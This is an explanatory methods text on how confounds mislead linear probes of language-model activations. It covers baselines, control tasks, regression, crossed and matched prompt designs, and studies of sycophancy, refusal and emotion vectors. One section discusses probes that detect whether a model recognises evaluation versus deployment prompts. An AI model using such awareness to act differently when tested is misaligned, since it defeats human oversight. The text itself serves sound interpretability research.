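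### What beating the baseline means

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a text classifier and a constant guess of the most common label. This is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't rule out confounds. A model computes its activations from the prompt, so a sufficiently powerful text classifier could match any probe. Beating a classifier that uses word counts shows only that some information is easier to read from the activations than from those counts. That information could be the target property or a confound that word counts capture badly.

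In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts detect sentiment with an AUROC of 0.83, while a probe reaches 0.97, because the meaning of phrases such as "not bad" depends on how the words combine. If sentiment were the confound in another study, the probe could outperform word counts by a similar margin just by detecting sentiment more accurately.

The baseline also improves with more data. In the same paper, a text classifier for toxicity scored 0.836 with 500 training labels and 0.904 with about 5,000. Many probing studies have only a few hundred prompts, so their baselines probably underestimate how well surface cues can predict the label.

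A probe that barely beats the baseline may still track the right property. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained text classifiers as a baseline for detecting answers that flatter or give in to the user. For Gemma-3-12B, these scored 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinions, and the probes scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher. With a baseline of 0.97, no probe could have gained more than 0.03, so these responses are a poor test of what the probe detects.

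A probe's margin over a text-only classifier can also change from one dataset to the next. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On XSTest, the probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. Tsatsos then applied probes and text classifiers trained on XSTest to OR-Bench, a benchmark containing toxic requests and harmless ones that sound harmful. The text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes between 0.669 and 0.840, so the smallest margin was 0.03. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Apparently, they had partly learned to detect how harmful a request sounds. Tsatsos could not have found this by testing on XSTest alone, and therefore recommends running the text-only baseline on at least one dataset that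 the probe was not trained on.

### Inspecting the most informative words

A logistic regression on word counts gives each word a weight, so the researcher can sort the vocabulary by weight and read both ends of the list. In the multiple-choice example, "following" and "option" would probably be near the test end and "please" near the chat end.

It is also worth computing how far a single word separates the classes. If a word appears in a fraction p of the positive prompts and q of the negative ones, its presence alone has an AUROC of

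0.5 + (p − q)/2.

A word found in 60% of positives and 10% of negatives therefore scores 0.75 by itself.

Some words that predict a prompt's label are part of the property being studied. Requests for help with violence often mention violence, and removing every such word would leave an unnatural prompt set. Weon and Kang point out that no statistic computed from the observed data can determine whether a cue is part of what a score should measure. The researcher therefore has to decide, and should record the decision before seeing the probe's results.

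After rewriting prompts to balance the suspicious words, the researcher should train the baseline again. If its score hardly changes, the classes probably differ in many words, as happens when they have different topics, and replacing a few words won't fix that.

### Subtracting the baseline

A natural next step is to subtract the baseline's accuracy from the probe's and treat the difference as the model's contribution. *Excess Separability* tests this idea on probes for contamination, or leaked benchmark questions. Its surface classifier combines four sets of features:

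- averaged token vectors from before the first layer
- sequences of three to five characters
- simple statistics such as length and the proportion of digits
- likelihoods from a separate language model that has not trained on the candidate texts

The surface classifier can reveal confounds in a prompt set without access to the studied model. On WikiMIA, a popular test set whose "seen" Wikipedia passages are older than its "unseen" ones, it separated the two groups with a balanced accuracy of about 0.86, so the paper draws no conclusion from probes on that set. On training and held-out text from the Pile, a public training corpus, it scored near chance, between 0.490 and 0.521, so those sets are well matched on the features it measures.

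Subtracting the surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's turned out to be unreliable. In simulated data with no contamination, a test based on the largest difference at any layer wrongly reported contamination 3% of the time when the surface classifier had 96 features, the same number as the activations. With 1,200 features, it did so 99% of the time. The extra features made the surface classifier harder to fit, and its accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570. The probe's apparent advantage came only from this weaker baseline. A researcher who adds every available surface feature to be cautious can therefore make the probe look better.

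*Excess Separability* compares accuracy across layers, so that the baseline's accuracy cancels out. It also estimates how accuracy from surface differences alone would vary with depth, by splitting questions the model hadn't seen into two groups that differ on a surface feature. The paper tested the method on a model whose developers had deliberately put benchmark questions into its training data, either 7 or 50 times. One of four comparisons was significant (p = 0.0075), but it involved the questions repeated 7 times, and those repeated 50 times should give a stronger signal. When the analysis included the uncertainty in the estimated surface differences, p rose to 0.0745, so the method did not detect the known contamination.

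### Control tasks

A text-only baseline measures how much the prompts give away. A control task measures how much a probe can learn by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed the idea for ELMo, an early language model, and for tasks such as labelling each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For that task, the procedure is:

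1. Train a probe on the real labels and measure its accuracy on new sentences.
2. Draw a random part of speech for each distinct word in the vocabulary, following the frequencies in the real data.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that label. If "dog" draws "verb", it is a verb in every sentence.
4. Train a second probe of the same kind on the same activations with these random labels.
5. Measure the second probe's accuracy on new sentences and compute

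selectivity = task accuracy − control accuracy.

The second probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its label.

| Probe | Task accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are equally good at the real task, but the large nonlinear probe can also memorise most of the random labels, so its success on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer reliably improved selectivity, but dropout, then the most popular way to constrain such probes, did not.

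In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) questioned the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. They ran the control task on GPT-2 with its trained weights and again with random weights. They tested two ordinary probes and a method that learns a prefix that prompts GPT-2 itself to produce the label.

| Method | Control accuracy, trained GPT-2 | Control accuracy, random GPT-2 |
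|---|---|---|
| Learned prefix | 74.5% | 7.7% |
| Nonlinear probe | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 48.8% | 35.8% |

If control accuracy depended only on the probe, the two columns would match. The learned prefix has the lowest selectivity of the three on the trained model. With random weights, however, it scored 13.1% on the real task, barely more than the 12.6% from always guessing the most common label, so it learns very little without a trained model. Its low selectivity may therefore mean that the trained model's representation makes words easy to identify, rather than that the prefix memorises more than the other probes. Hewitt and Liang noticed a related effect in ELMo, whose first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity, perhaps because the first layer makes word identity easier to read.

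Control tasks are also harder to apply to whole prompts, as Belinkov notes. The original version works because words recur. A prompt usually appears only once, so a probe trained on shuffled labels learns nothing that applies to the test prompts and should score at chance however powerful it is. The 10.6% score in the emotion study is an example. Shuffling is still useful because a score clearly above chance reveals a mistake in the analysis, such as using the test prompts to choose the best layer.

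Assigning arbitrary labels to groups of prompts can provide a control for a probe's accuracy. If the probe separates arbitrary sets of groups as well as it separates the target classes, its high accuracy doesn't show that the target is special. Tsatsos used such labels to test whether the direction for harmfulness changed unusually between a base model and its successors. The test divided XSTest into eight groups of related questions and computed a direction for each of the 35 ways to split them into two sets of four.

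Control datasets change the training data of the studied model instead of the probe's labels. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task because it never varied. A probe still predicted tense from one network's representations with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy was 82.9% when the network had trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors, since the probe's accuracy on a similar network fell from 82.5% to 61.4% when that network started from random vectors. Few researchers can retrain a large language model to run this control, but the result supports using token vectors from before the first layer as a baseline.

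### Regressing out confounds

When a prompt set contains confounds, some researchers try to remove them from the activations. They measure the confounds for each prompt in a vector f, fit a linear regression that predicts the activation h from f, and subtract the prediction:

r = h − (a + Bf).

Researchers then train a new probe on the residual r. If the new probe's accuracy falls to chance, they conclude that the original probe relied on the confounds.

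Sahoo and colleagues applied this method to the probe that had perfectly separated deductive questions (applying rules), inductive ones (generalising from patterns) and abductive ones (finding the best explanation) in Qwen3-14B. They regressed out the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's reply. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, barely above the 33.3% expected by chance, and they concluded that the whole separation came from format.

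The drop does not support this conclusion, because the design made it almost inevitable. A regression on source alone predicts each benchmark's average activation for all of its prompts, so the residuals average zero within every benchmark. This remains true after adding option count and length, because if a benchmark's residuals had a nonzero average, the regression could reduce its error by adjusting that benchmark's coefficient. Each benchmark contains exactly one type of reasoning, so the residuals also average zero for each type.

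A linear probe then can't achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from representations, proves that a linear classifier can do so if and only if the class averages differ. The proof that it can't when the averages are equal is short. A linear classifier's average score for a class is its score for the class's average activation, so every class gets the same average score. With the usual convex losses, replacing the individual scores with that average can't increase the expected loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a fitted logistic regression then gives every example the same score, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5 on the data used for fitting, although a nonlinear probe may still recover the label. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients slightly, so their class averages would have been only nearly equal.

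Accuracy would therefore have fallen to about a third even if Qwen3-14B represented the three types of reasoning perfectly. The result is about equally likely under both explanations, so it does not show that these representations are absent. The paper does show that 100% accuracy on these prompts is no evidence for them, because a probe for the source benchmark also scored 100%. According to its limitations section, removing source may remove genuine signal, and a regression on option count and length alone is left for future work.

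A more informative check in the paper compares deductive and inductive questions, which all had four options. A probe still separated them almost perfectly, so option count can't be the whole explanation. The probe could have used differences in vocabulary, topic or reasoning. The paper also reports that option count alone predicts the type with 33.3% accuracy, but this looks like a mistake, because two options always meant an abductive question. Guessing between the other two types would be right half the time, which gives 66.7% accuracy overall.

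Sahoo and colleagues also compared the model's written reasoning with a description of each type. The closest description matched the intended type in 42.5% of cases, against 33.3% by chance. This result doesn't depend on the regression, and it suggests the model reasons similarly on all three benchmarks. But the comparison used similarities between activations, which may miss real differences, and a model could distinguish the types of question without changing how it writes.

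### When the confound and the target overlap partly

Regression can mislead even when the overlap is incomplete. Let t be the target and c the confound, both scaled to have variance 1, with correlation ρ. Regressing out c leaves a fraction

1 − ρ²

of the target's variance. A correlation of 0.5 leaves 75%, 0.9 leaves 19%, and 0.99 leaves about 2%. Other variation in the activations need not shrink along with the target, so a probe that tracked only the target would lose accuracy too. The size of the drop therefore does not measure how much the original probe relied on the confound.

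Controlling for a confound sometimes removes what the researcher wanted to study. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of predicting alcohol misuse from brain scans while controlling for age. If age changes the brain in ways that affect the risk of misuse, removing everything predictable from age also removes part of the brain's effect on that risk. Controlling for reply length may cause a similar problem in the Qwen3-14B study, because different types of reasoning could require replies of different lengths.

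The regression must also keep training and test data separate. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* found that confound regression could push accuracy below chance, and that running the regression within each cross-validation fold removed this bias.

Regression works best when the prompt set has already separated the target from the confound. Weon and Kang wrote four versions of each of 353 programming solutions: correct or buggy, with or without added comments. They scored each version with a reward model, which rates the quality of answers. Comments raised the score by 0.083 for correct code and 0.154 for buggy code. After they regressed out nine layout features, these effects were −0.035 and +0.035, neither clearly different from zero. The gap between correct and buggy code changed by less than 0.01 because almost every correct program had the same layout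 features as its buggy version, so the regression subtracted the same amount from both.

The correction still depended on measuring the right features. Regressing out length alone increased the effect of comments on correct code from 0.083 to 0.620, because the reward model gave higher scores to some kinds of comment and lower scores to others. When Weon and Kang applied the nine-feature correction to a new style of comment, the effect changed from −0.159 to +0.195. They recommend always reporting the raw score alongside an adjusted one.

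## Writing prompts that separate a property from its confounds

Regression can't supply comparisons that a prompt set lacks, so researchers have to find or write the missing prompts. They can construct these prompts in several ways, but doing so can introduce new confounds.

### Crossed designs

A crossed design includes every combination of the target property and the confound. Two yes-or-no features give four combinations, or cells.

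Crossing changes what a probe learns in training. Suppose again that the target adds a vector u to the activation and the confound adds v. If a fraction p of the positive prompts and a fraction q of the negative prompts have the confound, the difference of means is

w = (u + pv) − qv = u + (p − q)v.

When the property and the confound always occur together, p = 1 and q = 0, so w = u + v. When the confound is equally common in both classes, p = q and w = u. A few counterexamples barely help, because w is still u + 0.8v when 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives have the confound.

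A crossed test set also shows how much each feature contributes to the score. In the earlier example, prompts scored 5 with both features, 4 with the target only, 1 with the confound only and 0 with neither. The target adds 4 whether or not the confound is present, and the confound adds 1. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) uses groups of four prompts in which two factors vary independently and the surrounding text stays fixed. It fits directions on 128 groups of names and tests them on 64 others, so a direction can't score well just because it matches particular names.

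The drawback is size. Each further yes-or-no confound doubles the number of cells, so a target and five confounds need 64.

### Crossing context with format

Devbunova crossed two prompt features that usually go together in studies of evaluation awareness. The first is context, whether a prompt exists to test the model (evaluation) or to get help from it (deployment). The second is format, either a benchmark template or casual text.

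| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Casual format | Opening lines from MuTual | ShareGPT messages |

MMLU, ARC and GSM8K are standard benchmarks of general knowledge, school science and mathematics. ShareGPT is a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and MuTual is a dialogue benchmark. Devbunova sorted the ShareGPT messages by the reasoning they required and kept those that suited MMLU, ARC or GSM8K. She then had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite them. For multiple-choice questions, she instructed it to give exactly four options and not to mark the correct one or mention an evaluation.

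She trained two kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and length-matched user messages, the contrast used in earlier studies, while the paired probe was trained on all four cells. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

| Prompts | Intended label | Standard probe | Paired probe |
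|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages in benchmark format | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Averaged over the cells, switching to benchmark format raised the share of messages the standard probe classified as "evaluation" by about 97 percentage points, while switching to an evaluation context raised it by about 2. For the paired probe, the increases were about 3 and 96 points. The paired probe performed about as well at the other layers reported in the paper, misclassifying 4.8% to 7.2% of the rewritten messages.

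Benchmark questions are also more formal than chat, so Devbunova had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite user messages in an academic tone without benchmark structure. The standard probe classified almost none of these rewrites as evaluation. Formal language alone therefore doesn't explain the probe's mistakes.

### What rewriting adds

The benchmark templates sometimes led DeepSeek-V3 to include an answer in the rewritten messages, for example by filling in an "Answer:" field. The standard probe classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation when these answers were present and 94–95% after Devbunova removed them. For multiple-choice rewrites that were also formal in tone, the rate rose from 51–68% to 88–91%.

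The leaked answers made the probe look less dependent on format than it was. One possible reason is that the probe reads the last token, and an unanswered benchmark question doesn't end with a solution. Rewriting artefacts can therefore hide a confound as well as create one, so researchers should read a sample of rewrites before interpreting scores on them.

Some artefacts are harder to see. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) reports that a simple classifier based on words and word pairs could detect when a language model had rewritten a mathematical problem. The classifier also worked on rewrites by other models. Its most heavily weighted features all concerned the phrasing and framing of the problem, not the mathematics. It was less accurate on rewrites made with an unrelated instruction, but still well above chance.

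Devbunova's design used DeepSeek-V3 only for the deployment prompts, so the paired probe could have learned to classify benchmark questions in DeepSeek-V3's style as deployment.

### Testing the repair

A larger problem with the paired probe is that every deployment prompt came from ShareGPT and no evaluation prompt did. Crossing context with format made format useless for predicting the label (p − q in the formula above is now 0), but source still predicts it perfectly (p − q is still 1).

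Classifiers readily exploit this kind of link. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) found that neural networks trained on data where the source predicts the label did well on similar data but generalised poorly when that link changed. Using the test data to choose the best training checkpoint did not solve the problem.

Devbunova tested the paired probe on a 20% sample of the same four cells, so the test can't show whether the probe relies on source. A random split can also put a user message in the training set and its rewrite in the test set. The two have the same content and label, so the probe can succeed by recognising the content.

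The perfect score on MuTual is suspicious, because those lines contain so little to suggest a test. The paired probe probably learned what MuTual lines look like. The MuTual lines are also shorter than the ShareGPT messages, because the length matching covered only the two cells used for the standard probe.

Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two safety benchmarks, and neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. Since these prompts come from evaluations, this is what we would expect if the paired probe had learned to recognize its training sources. However, many harmful requests read like messages from real users, so a probe that tracked whether a prompt looks like a test might also give them low scores.

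*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reused Devbunova's prompts to test whether models themselves could tell evaluation from deployment. On ordinary chat transcripts, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.676 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 0.644. On the crossed prompts, these fell to 0.508 and 0.491, and the best of 32 runs reached only 0.622. The two models correctly classified more than 90% of the benchmark questions as evaluation but almost none of the rewritten user messages as deployment. Across all the models, AUROC on the transcripts did not predict AUROC on the crossed prompts.

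These results, like those of the standard probe, depend on counting a rewritten user message as deployment. That label is based on where the message came from, which isn't in the prompt. A reader could reasonably take a neatly formatted question with four options for a test, whoever first asked it. So the rewritten messages can't distinguish a probe that tracks layout from one that tracks whether a prompt looks like a test.

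A better design would use the same source in both contexts. Heidari and colleagues did this with their 16 matched training pairs, so source, topic and length can't explain the difference. But the evaluation versions mention things such as a benchmark or a test, so the direction could track that vocabulary. A user's request for help writing a school test would be a useful diagnostic prompt, because it mentions a test but isn't an evaluation.

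### Filling an empty combination

Sometimes a dataset already covers most combinations, and the researcher only needs to add the missing one. Studies that probe for whether a model can answer a question correctly often mix easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training data ends. The model mostly gets the first kind right and the second kind wrong, so the probe can succeed by detecting the date of the event.

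*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* adds obscure questions about events before the cutoff. The answers were probably in the training data, but a small model is likely to get them wrong. One asks who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony (Rod Steiger). The full set has 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema, and Qwen3-1.7B answered them as follows:

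| Questions | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, before cutoff | 89 | 54 | 0 |
| Obscure, before cutoff | 51 | 102 | 0 |
| After cutoff | 95 | 246 | 147 |

Without the obscure questions, the combination "before the cutoff and wrong" contained only 54 questions, all well-known ones that the model missed. Adding the obscure questions raises the total to 156.

Adding the obscure questions does little to balance the set as a whole. Questions from before the cutoff account for 60% of the correct answers and 28% of the rest, a gap of 31 percentage points when calculated from unrounded figures. Without them, the gap would have been 36 points. The main benefit is that a researcher can now train a probe only on questions from before the cutoff, with 140 correct answers and 156 wrong ones. On this subset, a probe can't predict correctness by detecting whether a question falls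 before or after the cutoff.

On those questions, the probe beat the strongest text-only baseline by 3.0 percentage points, which is within the variation between test folds. On the obscure questions alone, it did 2.5 points worse than the baseline. These results provide little evidence that this model's activations predict correct answers better than the question's text does.

All 147 refusals were to questions from after the cutoff, so a probe for refusal could also succeed by detecting the date. Adding earlier questions is a less reliable fix here, because the researcher can't choose which ones the model refuses. The paper instead compares refusals with wrong answers among the later questions only, where the probe beat the best text-only baseline by 9.6 points. The cutoff can't explain this result, since all the questions compared come after it, but the comparison doesn't show whether the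 same signal would accompany refusals of earlier questions.

The cutoff label is also imprecise. Of the 488 questions labeled "after cutoff", 107 have answer dates before the cutoff given in the dataset's documentation.

### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two prompts that differ only in the feature under test. Linguists often use minimal pairs. BLiMP, a benchmark described in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), contains 67,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) requires that both sentences in a pair express the same message and differ by only one error. "The moon emerges" and "A moons emerge" don't qualify because the second sentence has more than one error.

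Unlike a crossed design, a minimal pair doesn't require the researcher to list the confounds. Anything the two prompts share, such as topic, length or source, can't explain a difference between them. But a small edit has to be enough to change the target property, which is easier for grammar than for whether a conversation is a test.

Changing one word can still change several properties. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested whether probes trained on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences also respond to other things that affect how acceptable people find a sentence, such as whether it describes a plausible event. The probes tracked both grammaticality and general acceptability, but grammaticality more strongly. Ungrammatical sentences are usually also less acceptable, so the pairs alone could not separate the two.

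The edited word is itself a confound, but researchers can reduce its influence by measuring activations later in the text. Sofroniew and colleagues used a message from someone whose ten-year marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately. Both versions continue with the same sentence about an anniversary party. In the early layers, activation along the "happy" vector differed between the two versions at the changed word but hardly at all in the shared sentence. In later layers, the difference persisted through the shared sentence and was large just before the model's reply.

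The later tokens could still carry forward the word "good" rather than an emotional reading of the message. Comparing statements that a user is or is not feeling some emotion makes this less likely. In early layers, the emotion's vector was about equally active at the emotion word in both versions. By the late layers, its activation had fallen to near zero in the negated version but remained high in the affirmative one.

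When no small edit isolates the property, researchers can match whole sets of prompts instead of pairs. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes how to do this for computer code. The researcher lists the features that surround the target, such as variable names, nesting and length, and measures how often each value occurs in real code. A generator then produces prompts in which those values occur at the same rates. Two of the generated sets differ only in the target's role, and their surroundings match on average. This method avoids rewriting just one class of prompts, but it balances only the listed features.

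### Pairs in which two items swap roles

Some confounds come from the structure of the task, which makes it possible to infer the right answer from information the researcher did not mean to test. Sion (2026) encountered this in *Before the Choice* when testing whether a model represents the option it doesn't choose. Each prompt describes a small network of paths with rewards at the end, and Gemma-4-31B-it chooses between two branches, A and B. Sion then uses a probe to try to identify a state on the rejected branch from activations recorded just before the answer.

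In the first version, the probe had to identify the final state of the rejected branch. In 300 pilot prompts, this was always the state with the lowest reward, so a program could find it by comparing the printed numbers. Sion changed the target to the state two steps along the rejected branch. But only two states were two steps from the start, one on each branch, so anyone who knew the state on the chosen branch could identify the other by elimination. In an exploratory analysis, a control that used this elimination got both prompts in a pair right 81.8% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the probe.

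Sion then redesigned the task. The rejected branch now splits into two continuations, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. Each prompt has a partner in which the two continuations swap roles. The model's choice, the set of labels and the number of times each label appears stay the same. A decoder that uses only these shared features must give the same answer for both prompts. The correct answers differ, so its accuracy across the pair can't exceed 50%.

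The probe compared the activation just before the model's answer with the activations at each candidate's label. Those label activations might reveal the answer by themselves, so in one condition Sion put the changed rules after the labels. Later text can't affect earlier activations, and a check of 1,000 pairs confirmed that the label activations were identical within each pair.

In this condition the probe was right 52.1% of the time, which is not distinguishable from chance (p = 0.18). It was right 70.3% of the time when the changed rules came before the labels, so that the label activations could reflect them.

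A chance-level result is informative only if the probe can detect something it should detect. In Sion's first attempt, the probe picked out the first state on the chosen branch from 12 candidates 39.9% of the time, below the 80% Sion had required in advance, so the attempt was inconclusive. With more data and a better layer, the probe reached 88.6%, and the 52.1% comes from this version. That result counts against a strong signal that this probe could read, but not against a weak signal or one in another form. Even above-chance accuracy would not have shown that the model simulates the rejected path, because the activations might only reflect which rules had changed.

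Role-swap pairs need careful balancing. In early versions of the new task, the dead-end path was shorter, so the number of times each label appeared revealed which path continued. Sion fixed this by lengthening the dead-end path.

Sion also had to correct the chance level. The original plan was to count a pair as a success only if the probe got both prompts right, and to treat 25% as chance. That figure assumes the two answers are independent. A probe that always gives opposite answers to the two prompts gets both right half the time by chance, and in simulations of such a probe, the planned test gave a false positive every time. Sion switched to accuracy on individual prompts, with 50% as chance and a significance test that treats related prompts as a group, and the false positive rate fell to 2.2%.

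### Controls in Anthropic's emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues combined several of these methods. Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself wrote the stories used to derive the 171 vectors. For each emotion, it wrote 12 stories on each of the same 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. This crosses emotion with topic, so the topic alone can't predict the emotion. The instructions also prohibited using the emotion word or its direct synonyms.

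To compute each vector, they averaged the activations over an emotion's 1,200 stories, starting at the 50th token of each story, and subtracted the average over all emotions. The vectors still sometimes responded to features unrelated to emotion. The researchers therefore recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues about things like programming and factual questions. They found the main directions along which these activations varied, p₁, p₂ and so on, and kept enough of them to account for half the variance. They then removed those directions from each emotion vector v:

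v′ = v − (v·p₁)p₁ − (v·p₂)p₂ − …

This projection reduces the influence of features that vary a lot in neutral text, which may include subject matter and formatting. It may not remove features that hardly vary there. The instructions for the neutral dialogues excluded emotionally charged topics, so danger and loss would rarely have appeared. The paper reports that the projection made scores less noisy from token to token but the main findings were the same without it.

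The prompts crossed emotion with topic, but they also needed to vary the characters' situations independently of emotion. The instructions included "situational context" as one way for the model to convey emotion. In the published examples for "desperate", one character has lost his job and his wife, and another visits a pawn shop as a last option after his rent cheque bounces. The vector could therefore represent having no way out, which is the alternative Peiris proposes. The paper itself says some dataset confounds probably remain.

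Hollowell found another limit when replicating the emotion vectors in Gemma 2 27B. On ordinary documents, the vectors' highest activations fell on tokens with no conceptual content at least 51.5% of the time, compared with 66.0% for random directions. The emotion vectors are therefore more meaningful than random directions, but a single activation peak is weak evidence of emotional content.

In a separate experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which the human and the AI assistant were each assigned an emotion at random. This let them test whether a vector represents the emotion of a particular character or of whoever is speaking. They found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and a nearly perpendicular set for the other speaker's. Both sets were the same whether the human or the assistant was speaking. If the two speakers had always shared an emotion,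 the researchers could not have told the two sets apart.

A probe trained on varied generated prompts can still pick up confounds. The team also looked for a signal of a character's emotion that persists when the character hides it or talks about something else. They trained a probe to distinguish 15 emotions in five kinds of dialogue, and its accuracy on held-out dialogues was between 39% and 83%, where chance is 6.7%. On natural documents, the passages that activated the probe most had little emotional content, and the activations were weak. The researchers concluded that the probe may have learned quirks of the generated dialogues.

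### Templates that vary only a quantity

A template can also keep the wording fixed and change a single number. One of Sofroniew and colleagues' templates reads "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", where X ranges from a safe dose of Tylenol (a brand of paracetamol) to a dangerous one. They report that as the dose increased, activation of the "afraid" vector just before the model's reply rose and activation of the "calm" vector fell.

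Apart from the number, the prompts share their topic, layout and vocabulary, so these can't explain the change in scores. Using several doses is a stronger test than using a single pair because the scores have to change in the right order.

A second template makes the user's mood an unlikely explanation because the user sounds cheerful in both versions. The user feels great, has no more pain, and asks for help getting more Tylenol after taking either 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg. Sofroniew and colleagues found no clear difference in the "terrified" vector's activation in the early layers at the digit that changes. In later layers, the vector was more active for the larger dose, especially just before the reply. The vector therefore responds to what the dose means in context.

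Several explanations still fit this result. The vector could track fear, physical danger or the need to warn the user, all of which increase with the dose. It could also partly track the size of the number. Researchers could test for this with a template in which larger numbers are safer, such as the minutes of air a diver has left. If the vector tracks fear or danger, its activation should fall as the number rises.

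Changing the Tylenol dose can't separate fear from danger, because both rise with the dose. The prompts would have to vary them independently, for example by describing one climber who is calm on a dangerous ledge and another who is terrified on a safe one.

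## Selecting prompts from a larger pool

Rewriting prompts can leave traces that a probe detects. A researcher with thousands of natural prompts can avoid this by selecting from them instead. They can select prompts so that two classes match on a confound, or select the prompts for which the predictions of competing explanations differ most.

### Matching on length

Devbunova matched benchmark questions and user messages on length before training her standard probe. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the first messages of ShareGPT conversations, so the probe could have separated many of them by length alone. Her procedure had three steps:

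1. Divide the benchmark lengths into 30 bins at the percentiles, so that each bin holds about the same number of questions.
2. Count the benchmark questions in each bin.
3. Sample the same number of user messages from the same range of lengths.

This gave 1,076 prompts per class, or about 36 per bin. Percentile bins are narrow where lengths are common and wide at the extremes, so the longest prompts may still differ in length within their bin. If a bin contains too few user messages, the researcher has to drop some benchmark questions or merge the bin with its neighbour.

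Devbunova measured length in characters, but models process tokens, and digits and symbols often take more tokens per character than ordinary words. It's therefore worth checking token counts too. The benchmark templates also made the rewritten messages slightly longer, which is a reason to match lengths after rewriting. Matching on length doesn't control for other confounds, such as format, which her standard probe still relied on.

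Matching also changes what a class contains. Half of the original user messages had 113 characters or fewer, while about half of the matched ones must have roughly 248 or more. Long messages probably contain more pasted text and code, so the matched sample no longer represents ordinary chat. *Group-matching algorithms for subjects and items* (Kiss, Gorman and van Santen, 2021) describes the same problem in autism research, where matching on IQ can leave only the autistic participants with very high IQs.

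### Matching on several features

Bins become impractical with more features. Ten bins for each of five features make 100,000 combinations, most of them empty. Nearest-neighbour matching instead pairs each prompt in one class with the most similar prompt in the other. The usual distance between prompts x and y is

d(x, y) = √ Σₖ ((xₖ − yₖ) / sₖ)²,

where xₖ and yₖ are their values on feature k and sₖ is that feature's standard deviation. Dividing by sₖ stops a feature with large numbers, such as length, from dominating. The researcher discards pairs whose distance exceeds a limit set in advance.

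When prompts are paired one at a time, the order affects how closely they match. Suppose two exam questions have 100 and 110 words, and the two available chat messages have 108 and 60. If the 100-word question is paired first, it takes the 108-word message and leaves the 60-word message for the other question. The gaps are then 8 and 50 words, for a total of 58. Pairing 100 with 60 and 110 with 108 reduces the total to 42. Optimal matching looks for the set of pairs with the smallest total gap. *Optmatch* (Hansen, 2007) describes software for this and recommends analysing outcomes within the matched sets, which in a probing study means taking the difference in score within each pair.

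Researchers can also reduce all the features to one number, the propensity score, which is the estimated probability that an item belongs to a particular class. The text-only baseline described earlier already estimates this probability for each prompt, so researchers could match prompts on its output. But Kiss and colleagues note that two items can have similar propensity scores and very different features. For example, a long, informal prompt and a short, formal one might both have an estimated 60% chance of being a test.

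When only the overall distributions need to match, Kiss and colleagues remove items until statistical tests find no significant difference between the groups on any listed feature. Checking every subset of N items would mean checking 2ᴺ subsets, so their simplest useful method removes one item at a time, choosing the item whose removal most improves the worst-matched feature. This can get stuck when two extreme items balance each other, since removing either one makes the match worse. Their software can therefore look several removals ahead.

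Psycholinguists have automated much of this work because they often need lists of words that differ in one respect and match in others. Match, a program from the MRC CBU, a cognitive science unit in Cambridge, selects the best-matching items from larger candidate sets. *LexOPS* (Taylor, Beith and Sereno, 2020) describes an R package that also handles crossed designs. The user specifies which features should differ between the cells, which should match and how closely. The software picks a random item from one cell, looks in every other cell for unused items within the tolerances, and discards the attempt if any cell has no match.

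One LexOPS example crosses the concreteness of words with how common their letter pairs are, and specifies 50 words per cell with identical lengths and closely matched frequencies. LexOPS accepts any table of items and features, so the rows could be prompts, with columns for length, number of answer options and rated formality.

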